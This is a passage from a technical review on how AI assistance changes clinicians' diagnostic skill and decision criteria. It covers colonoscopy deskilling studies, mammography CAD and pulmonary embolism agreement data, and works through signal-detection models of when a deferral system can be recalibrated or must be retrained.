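The experts in the last table could see the AI's advice, so the changes they showed might disappear without it. A radiologist with contingent criteria, for example, should return to her usual criterion and d′. But months of use could also change how she reads without the AI. If she has stopped searching the edges of an image, or has learned from the AI's marks to recognise a kind of tumour she used to miss, her unaided skill has changed. If she now needs a shadow to look worse before she worries about it, her unaided criterion has changed but her skill has not. A deferral model that sends cases to her without AI advice depends on her unaided skill and criterion.

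### How to measure a lasting change

Researchers would need to test the same experts without AI before the hospital adopts it and again some months later, on cases where the correct answer is known. They could then use the regression given earlier for the effect of AI, with A set to 0 before adoption and 1 after it. Because the AI is off both times, δ is the change in unaided skill and κ is the change in unaided criterion.

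Half the experts should start with one set of cases and half with another, so that nobody sees an image twice and differences in difficulty between the sets cancel out. Experts at a hospital without AI should take the tests on the same dates, to account for changes caused by workload and experience. Testing the experts again some weeks after the AI is removed would help distinguish a temporary habit from a lasting loss. Ideally, the hospital would mix the test cases into ordinary work, since the emergency doctors studied by Mohan and colleagues did not clearly use the same criterion in a simulation as in practice.

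A test of 50 positive and 50 negative cases is too small to show a moderate change in one radiologist. But with 20 radiologists, it has about an 80% chance of detecting an average change in d′ of 0.25. If the AI affects some radiologists more than others, the average change must be somewhat larger to have the same chance of being detected.

### Fewer adenomas on days without AI

The best-known evidence of a lasting change comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI in only one study. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for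 marking polyps in late 2021. From then on, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age, sex and symptoms made little difference.

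Both groups of procedures were AI-free, as the design above requires, but nobody knew how many adenomas the doctors had missed. The adenoma detection rate is the share of all patients in whom the doctor finds one, so it equals the prevalence multiplied by the hit rate. It leaves out false alarms, which here are patients without an adenoma from whom the doctor removes a harmless growth. Suppose that 40% of the patients had an adenoma before the AI arrived and that the false-alarm rate was 0.20. At least three different changes could then explain the fall:

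| | Patients with an adenoma | H | F | d′ | c | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 40% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 28.4% |
| After, stricter criterion | 40% | 0.56 | 0.11 | 1.40 | 0.55 | 22.4% |
| After, less skill | 40% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 22.4% |
| After, fewer adenomas to find | 31.5% | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.14 | 22.4% |

False alarms would fall by almost half if the endoscopists had become stricter, and rise by more than half if they had become less skilled. Pathologists examine the growths that doctors remove, so hospitals could measure false alarms by counting the harmless ones. But a doctor who withdraws the camera too quickly sees fewer growths of every kind, so her hits and false alarms would both fall, and she could look stricter when she had searched less. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time.

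The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), which suggests that the endoscopists were missing mainly less dangerous adenomas. This doesn't show whether they were applying a stricter criterion or searching hurriedly, because either would make them miss inconspicuous growths first. Advanced adenomas were also so rare that a drop of almost half in the number found might have gone undetected.

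### Other explanations for the fall

The patients may have changed between the two periods, because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Procedures rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have tired the doctors or left them less time. He also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

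The results with AI add to the doubt. In the second period, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI, which is also less than the 28.4% they found before they had it. Detection would fall both with and without AI if fewer patients had adenomas or the doctors were more tired. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that the doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it. If so, randomised trials that compare colonoscopy with and without AI exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in them do worse than usual without it. A comparison group of centres that never introduced AI could have helped to separate these explanations, but the study had none.

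The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the women accounted for about two thirds of the missing detections. The centres with the highest initial rates fell furthest, which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by an ordinary one.

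Some of the letters the journal published about the study discuss what endoscopists pay attention to. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, describe a "skill reallocation" in which endoscopists get less practice at spotting polyps and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which AI reduced endoscopists' eye movement and led them to mistake normal tissue for polyps more often. More false alarms would be evidence against a stricter criterion for calling something a polyp, but the AI was on during the experiment, so the result may not apply once it is taken away. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and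 Mori call their own study hypothesis-generating.

### Later colonoscopy studies

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the number of patients in whom the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

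| Study and group | Measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later | When the later AI-free procedures took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | At least one adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | On AI-free days, while AI was in use on others |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | After removal |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | After removal |

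After AI was removed, the experienced group's odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their odds before AI (95% interval 0.76 to 1.12). In the Polish study, the odds ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). A lasting loss as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely in the experienced Norwegian group, but a smaller loss would fit both studies. The inexperienced group's apparent gain after removal disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between endoscopists (odds ratio 1.03). The group's overall rate had risen because the three endoscopists who found the fewest polyps before AI performed few of the procedures after its removal.

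Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may exist only while doctors are using AI on their other cases and wear off afterwards. A quick recovery would fit a change of habit or criterion better than a loss of perceptual skill. The studies also measured different things. If the Polish endoscopists were missing mainly tiny adenomas, the Norwegian count of polyps over 5 mm would not show it. That count also includes harmless polyps, so it mixes hits with false alarms, and an endoscopist who overestimated sizes would score higher without finding more polyps.

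A Japanese study casts some doubt on the idea that using AI on some cases harms performance on cases done without it. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a centre that had AI in only half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and endoscopists who were already good at finding adenomas got better. Pedersen and colleagues point out, however, that ordinary experience gained over three years could have hidden a loss.

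The types of growths doctors find can also change while the total stays stable. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) notes that in the Japanese data, doctors found larger adenomas more often, and cancers more than twice as often, in the rooms without AI as in the rooms with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients were matched rather than randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed.

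The participants in these studies were qualified endoscopists or people well into their training. AI may affect beginners differently, since they are still learning the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study compared only six endoscopists.

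### Older software in American mammography

Research on an earlier generation of software recorded false alarms as well as hits. American regulators approved computer-aided detection for mammograms in 1998, and researchers followed 43 facilities from then until 2002. Seven installed the software and used it for an average of 18 months. Their hit rate rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only the rise in their false-alarm rate, from 9.8% to 12.8%, was statistically significant. Biopsies increased by a fifth, but the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed (4.15 before and 4.20 after).

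These rates give a d′ that fell from 2.15 to 2.13 and a c that fell from 0.22 to 0.07. By these figures, the radiologists became more liberal in calling mammograms positive but no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. But only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with the software, so the true change in d′ could be anywhere from about −0.3 to +0.25.

The same researchers also estimated the area under the ROC curve across all 43 facilities, adjusting for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. The area was 0.871 with the software and 0.919 without it, equivalent to d′ values of 1.60 and 1.98, so by this measure discrimination was worse with the software. This result can differ from the before-and-after comparison because the ROC analysis used the radiologists' graded assessments, not just their yes/no decisions, and included 36 facilities that never installed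 the software. The before-and-after comparison avoids differences between facilities, but it is too imprecise to rule out a loss of that size.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 without. Neither the hit rate nor the specificity differed overall, according to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*. HealthDay's *Computer aided mammograms may not be worth the cost* (2015) reports that all the examinations took place after 2003, when radiologists should have known the software well. The earlier rise in false alarms may have come from unfamiliarity and passed as radiologists learned which marks to ignore, but the software and the images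 had also changed.

Neither study can show what happened to unaided skill. Six of the seven facilities in the first study used the software for every mammogram once they had it, so they had no later unaided readings to compare with the earlier ones. Any lasting change in the radiologists therefore can't be separated from the effect of seeing the software's marks.

### Agreement with an AI for pulmonary embolism

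The longest record of experts using a modern AI in routine care comes from scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examined 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in an American health system that introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. The average radiologist agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged and 97% of those it didn't. Radiologists rejected 30% of flags at first and about 12% by the second year, but throughout, they diagnosed an embolism in 2–3% of unflagged scans.

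It is tempting to read the 84% as a measure of accuracy, or the fall in rejections as growing trust. For flagged scans, the agreement rate is

P(yes | flag) = pH + (1 − p)F

where p is the share of flagged scans that truly show an embolism, and H and F are the radiologist's hit and false-alarm rates on those scans. This is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose 84% of flags are correct. A perfect radiologist would accept exactly those and agree with 84% of flags. So would a radiologist who never looked at the scans and accepted 84% of flags at random, with a d′ of zero. The unflagged scans add a second equation, but three more unknowns.

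A change in the agreement rate over time is just as ambiguous. Suppose 90% of flags are correct and a radiologist has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25 on flagged scans, so she rejects 30% of flags. If she lowered her criterion from 0 to −0.73, her rejections would fall to 12%, and she would accept 52% of the false flags. Her rejections would also fall to 12% if she kept a neutral criterion and raised her d′ from 1.35 to 3.92, a very large improvement, but she would then accept only 2.5% of the false flags. Patients would fare very differently in the two cases.

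Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer several explanations. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, come to rely on them too much, or worried about liability if they rejected a flag and the patient turned out to have a clot. The group also changed, because five of the eight sites joined after roughly the first ten months. Radiologists called nearly the same share of all scans positive before and after the AI was introduced (10.1% and 10.3%), but that doesn't rule out a shift in their criteria, since more positive calls on flagged scans could have been offset by fewer on the rest.

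Follow-up scans provide some of the missing ground truth, but only for the 3.8% of patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed an embolism against the AI's advice, both the radiologist and the AI found no embolism in 54% of the follow-up scans. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, or the clot may have cleared after treatment.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate how the AI affects radiologists' diagnostic skill and how they weigh false positives against false negatives. They can do this because sites adopted the AI at different times and patients are assigned to radiologists almost at random. The results could show whether radiologists discriminate better with the AI than they did without it. But the system has analysed every scan since each site adopted it, so the hospitals would have to hide its result on some scans to find out whether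 radiologists' unaided reading has also changed.

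## Changes that recalibration can absorb

When a hospital measures its radiologist again and finds new hit and false-alarm rates, the simplest way to update its deferral model is to replace the old rates with the new ones and keep everything the model has learned about images. Whether this is enough depends on how the deferral rule uses the two rates.

### The deferral band

Suppose the classifier gives an image the probability p of showing cancer, and that these probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the images with a p of 0.3 do show cancer. Suppose also that the radiologist's errors are unrelated to the classifier's. She finds the same share of cancers whether p is low or high, and raises false alarms on the same share of healthy images. (Statisticians say that her evidence is independent of the classifier's given the truth.) Her chance of being right on the image is then

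pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

If p is below one half, the classifier would answer no. Asking her instead pays off when the cancers she would find, pH, outnumber the false alarms she would raise, (1 − p)F. If p is above one half, the classifier would answer yes. Asking her then pays off when the healthy images she would clear, (1 − p)(1 − F), outnumber the cancers she would miss, p(1 − H). So the system should defer when

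F/H ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ (1 − F)/(1 − H)

These limits define a band within which the radiologist decides. The classifier decides the other cases alone, answering no below the band and yes above it. This form of the rule does not appear in the published methods discussed below, but it follows directly from the deferral rule. The only information it uses about the radiologist is H and F.

The table applies the band to the radiologist's two possible histories. The error rates are worked examples, not findings, and assume that p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

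| | H | F | Band for p | System error, old band | System error, new band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20–0.80 | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| After, criterion moved | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.26–0.85 | 16.8% | 16.5% |
| After, skill improved | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.12–0.88 | 11.2% | 10.6% |

When her criterion becomes more liberal, the band moves up. She raises more false alarms on images that are probably healthy, so the classifier should decide more of those itself. She also misses fewer cancers, so her "no" is useful even when the classifier is 85% sure of cancer. When her skill improves, the band widens in both directions.

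In both histories the designers only have to re-estimate H and F, so a gain in skill that is the same on every kind of image does not require retraining.

### What a misplaced band costs

Leaving the old band in place after the criterion shift adds only three errors per 1,000 images. At the edge of the band, the radiologist and the classifier are equally likely to be right, so it makes no difference who decides. The gap between them grows in proportion to the distance from the edge, and the images that go to the wrong decision-maker are all close to it. The number of extra errors therefore grows roughly with the square of the distance by which the edge is misplaced. If her criterion had moved to −0.84 instead of −0.33, a shift two and a half times as large, there would be six times as many extra errors, with an error rate of 20.4% under the old band and 18.5% under the right one.

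Re-estimating the rates from a small sample can add almost as much error as keeping the old band. With 50 cancers and 50 healthy images, chance errors in the new H and F would misplace the band's edges enough to raise the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points on average. Keeping the old band raises it by 0.3, so the hospital would gain very little by re-estimating, and with about 33 of each it would gain nothing. A sensible compromise is to average the old and new estimates, giving the new ones more weight as cases accumulate.

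These losses would be higher if many images had a p near one of the band's edges. The calculation also weights a miss and a false alarm equally. If a miss is w times as bad as a false alarm, the designers should divide both limits on p/(1 − p) by w. With a w of 9, the radiologist's band runs from 0.03 to 0.31 before the criterion shift and from 0.04 to 0.39 after it. H and F are still the only numbers about her that the designers need to update.

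### Why rescaling a single score fails

Many deferral models learn from past decisions to give each image a single score, the expert's chance of being right on it, and never store H and F.

*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) shows that these scores can be badly wrong even when the expert has not changed. The paper examines a common design by Mozannar and Sontag that treats "defer" as one more class beside the possible answers. If the model gives this class probability s, the implied chance that the expert is right is s/(1 − s), which exceeds 1 whenever s is above one half. Verma and Nalisnick tested the design on small photographs with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five kinds of object and 20% on the other five, and the implied chance exceeded 1 for 39.4% of the test images.

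The alternative design uses a separate output, always between 0 and 1, to estimate the probability that the expert is correct. Its estimates differed from the expert's actual success rate by 3.0 percentage points on average. The older design's estimates were off by 7.6 points, even with values above 1 capped at 1.

Recalibration can't correct a valid score of this kind for the radiologist's criterion shift. It fits a curve that turns each old score into a new one, so images with the same old score must get the same new score. Before the shift, her chance of being right was 0.80 on every image, so every image had the same score. Afterwards, it is 0.73 on an image with a p of 0.2 and 0.84 on an image with a p of 0.8, so these two images need different scores.

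At best, the curve replaces 0.80 with 0.79, her new average. The band then runs from 0.21 to 0.79, but it should run from 0.26 to 0.85. Rescaling removes only about a twentieth of the errors that correctly updating H and F would remove.

The rescaled score would still pass the usual test of calibration, because she is right on 79% of the images with a score of 0.79. A score is calibrated with respect to a particular grouping of the cases if it matches the average within each group. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a rejector with a calibrated score minimises errors only if the grouping separates the cases the human should take from those the model should keep. A group that mixes images with a p of 0.2 and images with a p of 0.8 does not separate them.

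The remedy is to let the update depend on p as well as on the old score. If H and F are the same on all images, her chance of being right is a straight line in p, from 1 − F when p is 0 to H when p is 1. H and F determine the whole line, so this is still recalibration. Most systems estimate the expert's accuracy from the image alone. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend giving the rejector the classifier's output as well, because the rejector has to compare the expert with the classifier. They expect leaving it out to matter less when the classifier and the rejector share most of one neural network.

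Systems that follow an expert over time can have the same problem. Mou and colleagues' system receives a running record of whether the expert was right on the cases it deferred, but the record does not separate misses from false alarms. If half the images show cancer, the shift in the radiologist's criterion lowers her overall accuracy only from 80% to 79%, so such a record would barely change. The network might be able to infer from the images which kind of error she had made, but the simulations could not test this because the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time.

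The record also contributed little in those simulations. On the photographs, the system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored time, and withholding the record lowered its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Most of the gain came from learning in advance when in a session the expert tends to tire. The record was more useful when the expert's accuracy fell in a way that was not in the training data, but it still added no more than about 0.6 points for the annotator whose results Mou and colleagues single out.

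### Updating a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix lists how often the expert gives each possible answer to each kind of case. In a yes/no task it contains only two independent numbers, H and F. *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) uses the matrix to combine an expert's answer with a classifier's probability p that the correct answer is yes. A yes from the expert multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by H/F, and a no multiplies them by (1 − H)/(1 − F). The final answer is yes if the resulting odds exceed 1.

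Their method always asks the expert, so it is not a deferral model. In a yes/no task, however, it makes the same decisions as the deferral band, because the final decision follows the expert's answer whenever p is inside the band and the classifier's whenever p is outside. Deferring is therefore as accurate as combining, and the expert doesn't have to look at images outside the band. With three or more classes, the two methods are no longer equivalent, because combining can produce an answer that neither the expert nor the classifier ranked first.

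Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs that people had labelled online. On one, the error rate was 6.1% for the classifier, 4.6% for the people and 2.9% for the combination. On the other, a set of deliberately distorted images, the rates were 11.1%, 10.0% and 6.6%. A simpler version that described each person only by overall accuracy fitted less well, as one would expect if people confuse some classes more than others.

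The method outperformed both the people and the classifier with as few as ten labelled images, but this does not mean that ten cases are enough to recalibrate a deferral model after an expert has changed. With ten classes, the matrix has 90 free entries, and ten images provide almost no information about most of them. The method therefore starts by assuming that people are about as accurate as the classifier was in training, and equally accurate on every class. That assumption was good enough for these tasks, but it contains no information about the expert's criterion. A hospital that wants to detect a criterion shift still needs the larger samples calculated earlier.

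Kerrigan and colleagues also estimate the matrix without knowing the right answers, which would be valuable where only positive readings lead to a biopsy. Their procedure alternates between guessing the true classes and re-estimating the matrix. In a yes/no task, the information comes from how often the expert says yes at each value of p:

P(yes | p) = F + p(H − F)

This is a straight line from F to H. The table gives two points on it for each of the radiologist's histories.

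| | Yes answers at p = 0.2 | Yes answers at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 32% | 68% |
| After, criterion moved | 42% | 77% |
| After, skill improved | 27% | 73% |

A more liberal criterion makes an expert answer yes more often, both when the classifier rates cancer as unlikely and when it rates cancer as likely. Better skill makes her answer yes less often when cancer is unlikely and more often when it is likely. A hospital could therefore in principle tell the two changes apart without biopsy results, but only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate and its errors are independent of the expert's. If the same images mislead both, her answers will follow the classifier's probabilities too closely, and she will appear more skilled than she is.

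### When the expert and the classifier make the same mistakes

Independence is the weakest assumption behind the band, since in Taib and colleagues' mammography study, the readers were usually also wrong about the healthy images that the AI got wrong.

Nalisnick and colleagues analyze the extreme case, where the classifier already makes perfect use of everything the human can see. The human's answer then adds nothing, but the confusion-matrix method still counts it as new evidence and becomes overconfident. The band has the same fault. For an image with a p of 0.5, it assumes that the radiologist will be right 80% of the time. In the extreme case she will be right only half the time, so asking her does not improve the decision.

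They checked this on the distorted photographs that Kerrigan and colleagues had used. If the human and the classifier had independent information, calibrating the classifier better should improve the combination. But the best-calibrated classifier never produced the best combination. They also simulated humans with different kinds of information about pictures of skin lesions. The best-calibrated classifier gave the best results when the simulated human knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, none of which the classifier had. When the simulated human used the same image model as the classifier, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated classifier.

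The edges of a deferral model's band should depend on how the expert does on images near those edges. Suppose the radiologist finds 80% of all cancers, but only 60% of those with a p near 0.2, because she and the classifier miss the same faint tumours. With F still at 0.20, the lower edge should be at 0.25 instead of 0.20.

Shared errors sometimes make deferral more useful. In *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) study systems in which an AI clears the least suspicious images without a radiologist ("rule-out") or recalls the most suspicious ones ("rule-in"). The deferral band does both. They prove that rule-out performs better when the AI's and the radiologist's scores are more strongly correlated on cancers, and worse when they are more strongly correlated on healthy images. Under rule-out, a patient counts as positive only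 if both the AI and the radiologist find the image suspicious, so it helps if they recognise the same cancers and hurts if they mistake the same healthy images for cancer. For rule-in, the effects are reversed. If a radiologist's judgments come to resemble the AI's, the two edges of the deferral band may therefore need different corrections.

Designers can avoid the independence assumption by measuring the expert's performance separately at different values of p. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called CoDoC. CoDoC uses the score of an existing diagnostic AI without changing the AI, which helps when regulators or the manufacturer do not allow modifications. It estimates four smooth distributions of the score from past cases with a score, a clinical reading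 and a known outcome. It uses these to calculate how much better or worse the clinicians do than the AI at each score, and defers to the clinicians wherever they do better. A weight sets how much a missed cancer counts relative to a false alarm.

The smoothing is needed because positive cases are rare. Without it, many pairs of thresholds look equally good on a small sample, and the choice among them is arbitrary. For British breast screening, Dvijotham and colleagues fitted CoDoC on 12,169 cases, of which 243 were cancers, and used another 48,586 to choose settings such as the amount of smoothing. They tested it on women it had not been fitted to. Two readers with an arbitrator had a hit rate of 67.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. CoDoC, deferring to the same readers, had rates of 68.3% and 3.1% and reduced their workload by two thirds.

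If the clinicians change, a hospital can re-estimate the four distributions. This resembles recalibration because the AI itself does not change, but it requires more cases because it estimates whole curves rather than two numbers. CoDoC can also improve results only if the score helps identify which cases to defer. Dvijotham and colleagues show that, for two of five commercial systems that detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays, no deferral rule based on the score could have significantly improved results.

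*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) criticises a related approach from economics for assuming that a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI assigns. It points out that this assumption typically fails when the person's information and the AI's are correlated given the true answer. The problem matters most if designers also want to change what the AI shows, because people's accuracy at each probability under one display may not carry over to another.

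### Experts who see the AI's answer

So far the radiologist has judged deferred images without knowing what the classifier thinks. If the system shows her its yes or no, she may use contingent criteria, and she then has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate for each answer. The rates after a no, H₋ and F₋, determine the lower edge of the band, and the rates after a yes, H₊ and F₊, determine the upper edge:

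F₋/H₋ ≤ p/(1 − p) ≤ (1 − F₊)/(1 − H₊)

Suppose her d′ stays at 1.68 and she shifts her criterion by 0.65 to favor the classifier's answer. Her hit and false-alarm rates are 0.93 and 0.42 after a yes, and 0.58 and 0.07 after a no. The correct band widens from 0.20–0.80 to 0.11–0.89. She contradicts the classifier only on strong evidence, so her opinion is worth having even when the classifier is fairly sure.

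Pooling her answers would hide this. Across the images in the original band, her pooled hit rate is 0.81 and her false-alarm rate is 0.19, almost the same as before. A designer who looked only at these rates would keep the original band and get an error rate of 15.5%, instead of the 15.0% that the right band gives.

Recalibration can therefore absorb contingent criteria, but the designers have to estimate four rates instead of two. If they assume that her skill is the same after either answer, they need only three numbers, one d′ and two criteria. If she sees the probability itself, they could model her criterion as a linear function of log(p/(1 − p)), which also takes three numbers. An expert who weighed the probability perfectly would never do worse than the classifier, so the only reason to keep images from her would be to reduce her workload. The radiologists whom Agarwal and colleagues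 studied were far from that ideal.

She may also simply copy the classifier on some images. If she does so on a random fraction q of them and judges the rest as before, her chance of being right is

q × (classifier's chance) + (1 − q) × (her own chance)

This chance is at least as high as the classifier's exactly when her own is. So the right band stays the same however often she copies, but each deferral gains only 1 − q times as much as before. In the example, deferral lowers the error rate from the classifier's 25% to 16% if she never copies, but only to 20.5% if she copies half the time.

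Pooled rates are misleading here too. If she copies half the time, her hit rate on the deferred images falls from 0.80 to 0.73 and her false-alarm rate rises from 0.20 to 0.27. Recalibrating on these figures would narrow the band to roughly 0.27–0.73. The system would then defer only the images on which the classifier is least reliable, so copying would harm her results more, and the next update would narrow the band again. The band stops narrowing at 0.30–0.70. At that point the system defers 40% of images instead of 60% and has an error rate of 21.0%, although her own judgment has not changed.

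Keeping separate rates for the classifier's two answers also solves this problem. Copying half the time gives the same rates as the coin-tossing described earlier (0.90 and 0.60 after a yes, 0.40 and 0.10 after a no). With these rates, the formula above gives the correct band of 0.20–0.80. The designers don't need to know whether she copies the classifier or shifts a threshold. This is useful because Bartlett and McCarley could not distinguish the two explanations using people's answers.

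### How experts respond to a deferral

Knowing that the system has deferred a case can change an expert's decision, even if the system shows no answer. Designers usually test deferral models on old records and assume that people will decide as they did without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician read nine written cases and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The first three cases came without AI. In the other six, half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with a message that it deferred to the clinician.

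On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, the clinicians' treatment decisions were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. Withholding the predictions recovered part of this loss. But clinicians who saw the deferral message left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than they had without AI, especially if they had never used AI at work. They had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral gave no information about whether the patient had the condition. The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue or practice may have contributed to the difference.

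The wording of the message matters too. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that, in experiments with images from wildlife conservation, people did significantly better when they learned that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction.

A hit rate measured before the AI was introduced, or in a test without the deferral message, may therefore be wrong for the cases the system defers. If the message changes the expert's two rates by the same amount on every kind of case, recalibration can correct for the change, provided the hospital measures the rates on deferred cases with the same message on the screen. Mou and colleagues add that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when an expert has recovered, which is another reason for random audits.

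## Changes that require retraining

A single new pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot describe an expert who has become better at judging some images and worse at judging others. Suppose half of the mammograms show fatty breast tissue and half show dense tissue, where tumours are harder to see. Before the AI arrived, the radiologist had a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on fatty images, and 0.70 and 0.30 on dense ones. The AI marks suspicious areas mainly in dense tissue. After some months she has learned from its marks what to look for there, but she searches fatty images less carefully, and her rates on the two types have swapped. (This is a worked example, not a finding.)

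Her overall rates are 0.80 and 0.20 both before and after the swap, so her pooled d′ stays at 1.68 and her pooled criterion at 0. A hospital that looked only at these totals would conclude that nothing had happened. But the deferral model had given her a wide band on fatty images (p from 0.10 to 0.90) and a narrow one on dense images (0.30 to 0.70), and both are now wrong. If p again takes every value between 0 and 1 equally often, the system makes these errors:

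| | Fatty images | Dense images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap, right bands | 9% | 21% | 15% |
| After, old bands | 25% | 13% | 19% |
| After, one band for all images (0.20–0.80) | 22% | 10% | 16% |
| After, bands refitted for each type | 21% | 9% | 15% |

Recalibrating on her pooled rates leaves the error rate at 19%, because those rates have not changed. Re-estimating H and F separately for each type brings it back down to 15%. A model that never distinguished the two types would have an error rate of 16% before and after the swap, so using the outdated distinction is worse here than making no distinction.

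If her criterion is neutral, the extra error on a type of image is (a − b)², where a is her true accuracy on that type and b is the accuracy the model assumes. After the swap, the gap between a and b is 0.20 on both types, so the old bands add 0.04, or four percentage points, of error. With one band for all images, the gap is 0.10 and the extra error is one percentage point.

### A criterion that differs by type

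The same problem can arise when skill stays constant. Suppose the radiologist starts with rates of 0.80 and 0.20 on every image. After working with the AI, she calls dense images positive on weak evidence, because the AI often found cancers there, and calls fatty images positive only on strong evidence. Her d′ is still 1.68 on both types, but her criterion is now −0.84 on dense images and +0.84 on fatty ones.

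Pooling her answers has the same effect as averaging two radiologists with these criteria, so d′ appears to be 1.21 and the criterion 0. A hospital would think that she had lost skill and kept her criterion, when in fact she kept her skill and changed her criterion. With the old band, the system's error rate is 20.4%. Recalibrating on the pooled rates lowers it only to 19.9%, while using separate rates for each type lowers it to 18.5%.

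Recalibration is therefore enough if her rates have changed in the same way on all the images that the model treats alike, and otherwise the model needs retraining. Knowing whether her criterion or her skill has changed is not enough to decide between the two.

### Types that the model has to learn

Hospitals often record breast density, so the designers in these two examples could re-estimate her rates for dense and fatty images without retraining anything.

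Even if nobody had recorded density, recalibration might still correct the swap in skill. The old model gave fatty images a score of 0.90 and dense ones 0.70, so the score is enough to distinguish the two types. A curve that turns 0.90 into 0.70 and 0.70 into 0.90 would correct the model. But some common recalibration methods allow only curves that never fall. The best of those is flat at 0.80, which leaves the error at 16%.

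Retraining is necessary when the expert's performance starts to differ between cases that have the same old score. Suppose the radiologist used to have rates of 0.80 and 0.20 on every image, so every image had the same score. Now she has rates of 0.90 and 0.10 on images with a certain texture and 0.70 and 0.30 on the rest, and nobody has recorded which images have it. No adjustment of the old score can separate the two groups. The designers have to refit the deferral function on new decisions so that it can detect the texture.

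In this case the old system's error rate stays at 16%, and retraining would lower it to 15%. The possible reduction equals the variance of her accuracy across the two groups (0.10² = 0.01), so retraining is worthwhile only if her accuracy varies a lot from one kind of image to another.

### Classifiers that have specialised

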